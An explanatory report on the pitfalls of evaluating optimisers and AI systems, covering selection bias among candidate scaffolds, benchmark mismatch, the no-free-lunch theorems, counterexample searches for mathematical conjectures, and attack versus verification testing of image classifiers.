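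One of their examples is a family of rules for the knapsack problem that differ only in a number ρ. Each rule sorts items by value divided by weight^ρ and packs them in that order, skipping any that don't fit. Setting ρ = 0 sorts by value, and ρ = 1 sorts by value per kilogram. On the three-item bag, both of these rules pack A first and reach a total value of 12. With ρ = 2, the scores are 0.33 for A, 0.36 for B and 0.32 for C, so the rule packs B, skips A, adds C and reaches the optimum of 17.

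As ρ rises, any two items swap places at most once. A and B, for instance, swap at about ρ = 1.58. An instance with 60 items has 1,770 pairs, so the rule can behave in at most 1,771 different ways on it. Because of this limit, the number of sample instances needed for reliable tuning grows only with the logarithm of the number of items.

The guarantee is only relative to the best setting in the family, which may still be poor. In the two-item example from the start of the report, one item weighs 1 and is worth 2, and the other weighs 10 and is worth 10. The rule finds the optimum for that example only if ρ is below about 0.70, and for the three-item bag only if ρ is above 1.58. If a firm's instances are split evenly between these two types, every value of ρ fails on at least half of them.

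### The best of fifty equal candidates

Many developers choose the candidate that scores highest on a sample, then report that same score. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true accuracy of 50% and each answers 100 questions. Their scores will have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the highest will average about 61%. On new questions the chosen candidate will average 50%, so its score will seem to drop by 11 points even though the candidate has not changed.

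If the candidates do differ, the winner's lead is partly real. If their true accuracies average 50% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score on 100 questions is about 62%, but the winner's true accuracy averages only about 51.7%.

Gideoni and colleagues found drops of this size when they tested program evolution on agent scaffolds. A scaffold is a program that calls a language model several times to answer one question, for example to draft an answer and then check it. Each search method evaluated about 50 to 90 scaffolds on the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and kept the best. When the team tested the winners on the 2025 questions, every method's winner scored more than 10 points lower.

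The 2025 questions were probably harder, because a handwritten scaffold that asks the same question several times and takes the most common answer also lost about 5 points. That leaves at least 5 points of the drop to be explained by selection. A second test supports this explanation. When the team ran the winning scaffolds ten times on the 2024 questions, the scaffolds scored lower than they had during the search, and harder questions can't account for that drop because the questions were the same.

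After the more careful tests, ShinkaEvolve's scaffold had a 49% chance of beating one found by random sampling in a single run. Neither beat the handwritten majority vote.

The team estimated that reducing the standard deviation of a scaffold's score to 0.5 points would take about 60 answers to each question, more than 20 times the usual amount of testing. It recommends a *cascade*, which tests every candidate on a small set of questions and retests only the promising ones on a larger set. In the example with 50 equal candidates, retesting the top five on 1,000 fresh questions lowers the expected winning score from 61% to 51.8%. This takes 10,000 answers, while testing all 50 candidates on 1,000 questions would take 50,000. With a cascade, random sampling found a scaffold that matched a majority vote over ten answers on the 2025 questions.

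Repeated runs reduce the randomness in the model's answers but don't add questions. AIME has 30 questions a year, so ten runs give 300 answers to the same 30 questions. Even if those questions were a random sample of competition mathematics, Hoeffding's margin of error would be 25 percentage points. Results on a small set of tasks can also be due to chance. Gideoni and colleagues' sequential baseline beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten competitions. If the two were equally likely to win each competition, the baseline would still win six or more 38% of the time.

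### Test tasks that differ from the work

A large test set does not help if its tasks come from the wrong source. Suppose two language models tie on an index of public benchmarks, and a research firm tries both on tasks from its own work. Staff grade the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee, and one model averages 82% while the other averages 65%. More benchmark questions would have measured the tie more precisely but would not have revealed this difference.

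Differences between test conditions and use can also change models' scores while largely preserving their ranking. In 2019 Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for two standard image-recognition benchmarks, following the original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and by 11 to 14 points on the larger ImageNet, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. The team attributed the drops mainly to slightly harder images, not to years of reusing the old test sets.

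When optimisers' scores do not carry over to new tasks, their ranking sometimes still does, but nobody can tell from the benchmark alone whether it will. Several neural routing solvers, for example, beat random insertion on evenly spread cities but lost to it on real maps.

A small random sample of the real work may therefore be more useful than a large benchmark. The delivery firm can estimate the success rate on its own planning problems to within about 14 percentage points by testing a random sample of 100. Testing 10,000 artificial instances gives an estimate to within 1.4 points, but only for the artificial instances.

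### The no-free-lunch theorems

Results on randomly sampled tasks support claims only about the source of those tasks. Some developers go further and call their method the best general-purpose optimiser. But Wolpert and Macready proved in 1997 that no method can be best on average over all possible objectives. Pošík explains informally that any two algorithms that never score the same candidate twice perform equally well when averaged over all problems.

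If three candidates, a, b and c, each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible objectives, few enough to check completely. Two methods each score two candidates and keep the better one. The first scores a and then b. The second scores c, then b if c scored 1 or a if c scored 0.

| Scores of a, b, c | Best found, a then b | Best found, starting with c |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 |
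| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 6 | 6 |

The totals are equal because the scores seen so far carry no information about the rest. Whatever c scores, a scores 1 on half of the remaining objectives and 0 on the other half. For the same reason, a search that always moves towards worse scores does as well on average over all objectives as one that moves towards better scores.

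The theorem can also hold for a subset of the possible objectives. Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that it holds for a set of equally likely objectives exactly when the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that any shuffle of an objective's scores among the candidates gives an objective that is also in the set. The three objectives with a single 1 form such a set. If we remove the one where c scores 1, the set is no longer closed, and the method that checks a and then b always finds the 1, while the other method finds it only half the time. When some objectives are likelier than others, the condition is that every shuffle of an objective is as likely as the original.

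Real problems rarely meet this condition. A travelling salesman instance with five cities has 12 possible tours and ten links between cities. The five links that a tour leaves out form another tour, so the two lengths add up to the total of all ten links. Shuffling the 12 lengths among the tours would usually break this rule, so the shuffled lengths would not match any set of distances. A search can use the rule by scoring one tour and its partner to get the total, then scoring one tour from each of the other five pairs, which gives all 12 lengths after seven evaluations. Random guessing would need up to 12 to be sure of finding the shortest tour.

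Sets of objectives that are closed under permutation are also rare. With three candidates and scores of 0 or 1, 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed. With four candidates, 31 of 65,535 are, or about 0.05%. Igel and Toussaint showed in 2003 that the share quickly shrinks towards zero as the number of candidates grows.

The size of most objectives is another reason to doubt that the theorem's average over all objectives matters. An arbitrary rule that scores each packing of 60 items 0 or 1 takes about 144 petabytes to write down, whereas a 60-item knapsack instance takes fewer than 500 bytes if each weight, value and limit is a 32-bit number. Nearly all the objectives in the average are tables of random scores that would be impractical to store and that no one would want to optimise.

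The theorem refutes the claim that one method is best on every conceivable problem. It also means that benchmark results are not evidence about other problems unless those problems share some structure with the benchmark. Anyone who claims that an optimiser is generally better therefore has to name the kind of problem, such as smooth functions of up to 40 variables, and test a fair sample of those problems.

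But the theorem doesn't show that all optimisers are equally good in practice, or that a method that wins on some real problems must lose on others. It counts only evaluations of different candidates, so a method that repeats candidates, as the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm often does, can be worse than average, and one that needs less computing per evaluation can finish sooner. The theorem covers only methods that learn about a problem by scoring candidates, so it doesn't apply to Concorde, which uses the distances between cities to compute bounds.

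### When a search finds no counterexample

Mathematicians face an extreme form of the same question when they search for a counterexample and find none. A conjecture covers infinitely many cases, and one exception refutes it. Exceptions don't occur at a steady rate, as failures do in random trials, so a search that finds none doesn't support the kind of inference that 300 trials without a failure would.

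AlphaEvolve searched for counterexamples to three well-known conjectures in the experiments behind *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and found none.

| Conjecture | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sendov's | If all zeros of a polynomial are within distance 1 of the origin, each zero has a point where the slope is zero within distance 1 of it | Proved in 2026 |
| Crouzeix's | Applying a polynomial to a matrix gives a result at most twice as large as the polynomial's greatest size on a certain region of the plane, called the matrix's numerical range | Proved in 2026 |
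| Sidorenko's | Among networks with the same share of lines, random ones contain the fewest copies of any bipartite pattern | Refuted in 2026 |

A bipartite pattern is a small network, such as a square, whose points split into two groups with lines only between the groups. Under the conjecture, if half of all possible lines are present, at least 1/16 of the ways to place a square's four corners will have all four sides.

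The failed search for a counterexample to Sendov's conjecture correctly suggested that the conjecture is true. *A digestion of the proof of Sendov's conjecture* (Tao, 2026) explains how the proof works. The distance limit of 1 can't be lowered, because x² − 1 has its zeros at 1 and −1 and its only flat point at 0, at distance 1 from each. A good search will therefore find polynomials that reach the limit but none that exceed it.

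The search result for Crouzeix's conjecture was also correct. Here too, one example reaches the limit, since the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), combined with the polynomial x, gives a ratio of exactly 2. Before 2026, mathematicians had lowered the proven upper bound from 11.08 to 1 + √2, or about 2.414 (Luo, 2026, *Two Boundary-Certificate Proofs of the Crouzeix Theorem*), so any counterexample would have had a ratio between 2 and 2.414. Several proofs that the upper bound is 2 appeared in 2026, and Luo checked two in Lean.

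Sidorenko's conjecture is false. *Tensor Amplification and Spectral Transfer for Sidorenko-Type Inequalities* (2026) cites a paper that gives a counterexample, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) includes further ones. *Conjugacy Class Averages and Sidorenko's Conjecture* (2026) reports that Sidorenko had already proved the conjecture for trees, even cycles and complete bipartite patterns, so no search limited to those patterns could have found a counterexample. A search over other patterns can still fail if it uses the wrong pattern or too small a network.

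A researcher can gauge how much evidence a failed search for a counterexample provides by running the same search on a claim known to be false. For Sendov's conjecture, the distance of 1 could be lowered to 0.99, which x² − 1 violates. For Crouzeix's, the factor of 2 could be lowered to 1.9. If the search misses the known counterexamples to these false claims, its failure on the original conjecture is no evidence that the conjecture is true. Finding them is less informative, because a counterexample to the original conjecture may look nothing like the examples that come close to its limit.

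### A small counterexample that everyone missed

It's tempting to think that any simple counterexample to a famous conjecture would have come to light long ago. The Jacobian conjecture shows otherwise. It concerns maps that use polynomial formulas to send each point (x, y, z) to another point. If a map multiplies all small volumes by the same factor, other than zero, the conjecture claims that no two points land in the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with the AI model Fable, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. It has three formulas:

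- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map doubles every small volume and mirrors it, yet it sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to the point (0, 2, 0). Readers can check the two points by hand in a few minutes, and one page of algebra shows that the volume factor is the same everywhere. Mathematicians had worked on the conjecture for decades without finding this counterexample, so even long expert effort can miss a small exception.

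### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

Other counterexamples are far too large for any search. The Hirsch conjecture concerns shapes with flat sides, such as cubes, in any number of dimensions. Warren Hirsch proposed in 1957 that anyone can walk along the edges from any corner to any other in at most n − d steps, where n is the number of sides and d the number of dimensions (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*). A cube has six sides and three dimensions, so the limit is 3, and its opposite corners are exactly three edges apart. The number of steps matters because the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, walks along edges from corner to corner.

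Francisco Santos refuted the conjecture in 2010 with a shape whose longest walk is 1.05 times the limit (Huiberts, *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). Attention then turned to a weaker version, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which allows any limit that is a polynomial in n and d. Polymath3, an open online collaboration run by Kalai, tried to settle it in 2010 (Kalai 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Huiberts writes that some experts expected it to be true and others false, and that most would not bet either way. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a disproof with a Lean certificate.

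Checking individual shapes could not have settled this version, because a walk of any length on a single shape is within the limit set by some polynomial. The disproof has to describe an infinite family of shapes and prove that their longest walks eventually exceed every polynomial.

The new shapes are also enormous. Huiberts reports that the smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions. Storing the digits of that number at one byte each would take about ten million one-terabyte drives.

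The disproof hardly affects people who use linear programming to bound their solutions. Real simplex programs differ from the idealised walk, for example by slightly changing the problem's limits. Huiberts and colleagues had already proved that simplex methods with such changes run in polynomial time.

### Attacking an image classifier and verifying it

For image classifiers, researchers use both kinds of test to check whether a small change to a picture can change the label. On CIFAR-10, a common rule lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. A picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Even counting only whole steps, there are about 10^3780 allowed versions of one picture, so nobody can try them all.

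An attack searches for an allowed change that makes the classifier mislabel a picture, usually by following the slope of the network's loss with respect to the pixels. If it succeeds, the changed picture proves that the classifier can fail. If it doesn't, a better attack may still succeed, so the share of pictures that survive is an upper limit on the share that are safe. A verifier certifies a picture only when it proves that no allowed change alters the label, so the share it certifies is a lower limit.

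| Result on CIFAR-10, 8 steps allowed | Accuracy on unchanged pictures | Accuracy on changed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Attack search (Amini and colleagues, 2024) | over 90% | at most 75% |
| Verification (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) | about 53% | at least 35% |

These figures come from two different networks, so the true value for either one need not lie between 35% and 75%. The network in the first row is very large, and verifiers can't usefully bound networks of that size. To make certification possible, De Palma and colleagues trained a smaller network so that simple bounds work well on it. This training lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

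A verifier can work like branch-and-bound. Suppose one colour value x may lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and the classifier's label stays the same as long as the margin 0.7 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 0.5) is above zero. Here max(0, x) lies between 0 and 1, and max(0, x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5. Bounding these terms separately shows only that the margin is at least 0.7 − 1 + 0 = −0.3, so the label might still change.

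The verifier then splits the range at 0.5. If x is 0.5 or less, the last term is zero and the margin is 0.7 − x, which is at least 0.2. If x is above 0.5, the margin is 0.7 − x + x − 0.5, which is exactly 0.2, so the label is safe for every x. A large network has at least hundreds of thousands of such terms, and each may need its own split.

Attack results have misled researchers before. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had recently accepted. Seven of them made the slope of the loss useless to an attacker without making the classifier much safer, so the developers' own attacks, which relied on that slope, had failed. Attacks adapted to each defence broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Researchers now often use AutoAttack, the test in the first row of the table, which is a fixed set of four attacks including one that doesn't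 use slopes. It sets a common minimum standard, but an attack designed for one particular network may still find more failures.

Random sampling can also certify a classifier against every allowed change, if the classifier is built for it. In *randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, the classifier adds random noise to many copies of a picture and returns the most common label. A theorem guarantees that any small change to the picture shifts the chance of each label only slightly.

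Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 99,000 of 100,000 noisy copies get the label "ship". With 99.9% confidence, the true probability of "ship" is then at least 98.9%. The theorem guarantees the label for every change whose length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most 1.14, such as changing each of the 3,072 values by 0.02.

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues used this method to certify 71% accuracy on ImageNet for changes of length up to 0.5. An ImageNet picture usually has about 150,000 values, so a change of length 0.5 spread evenly across them moves each by only about a third of a step on the 0–255 scale. The certificate covers the smoothed classifier, which must label many noisy copies of each picture, but not the original network on its own.
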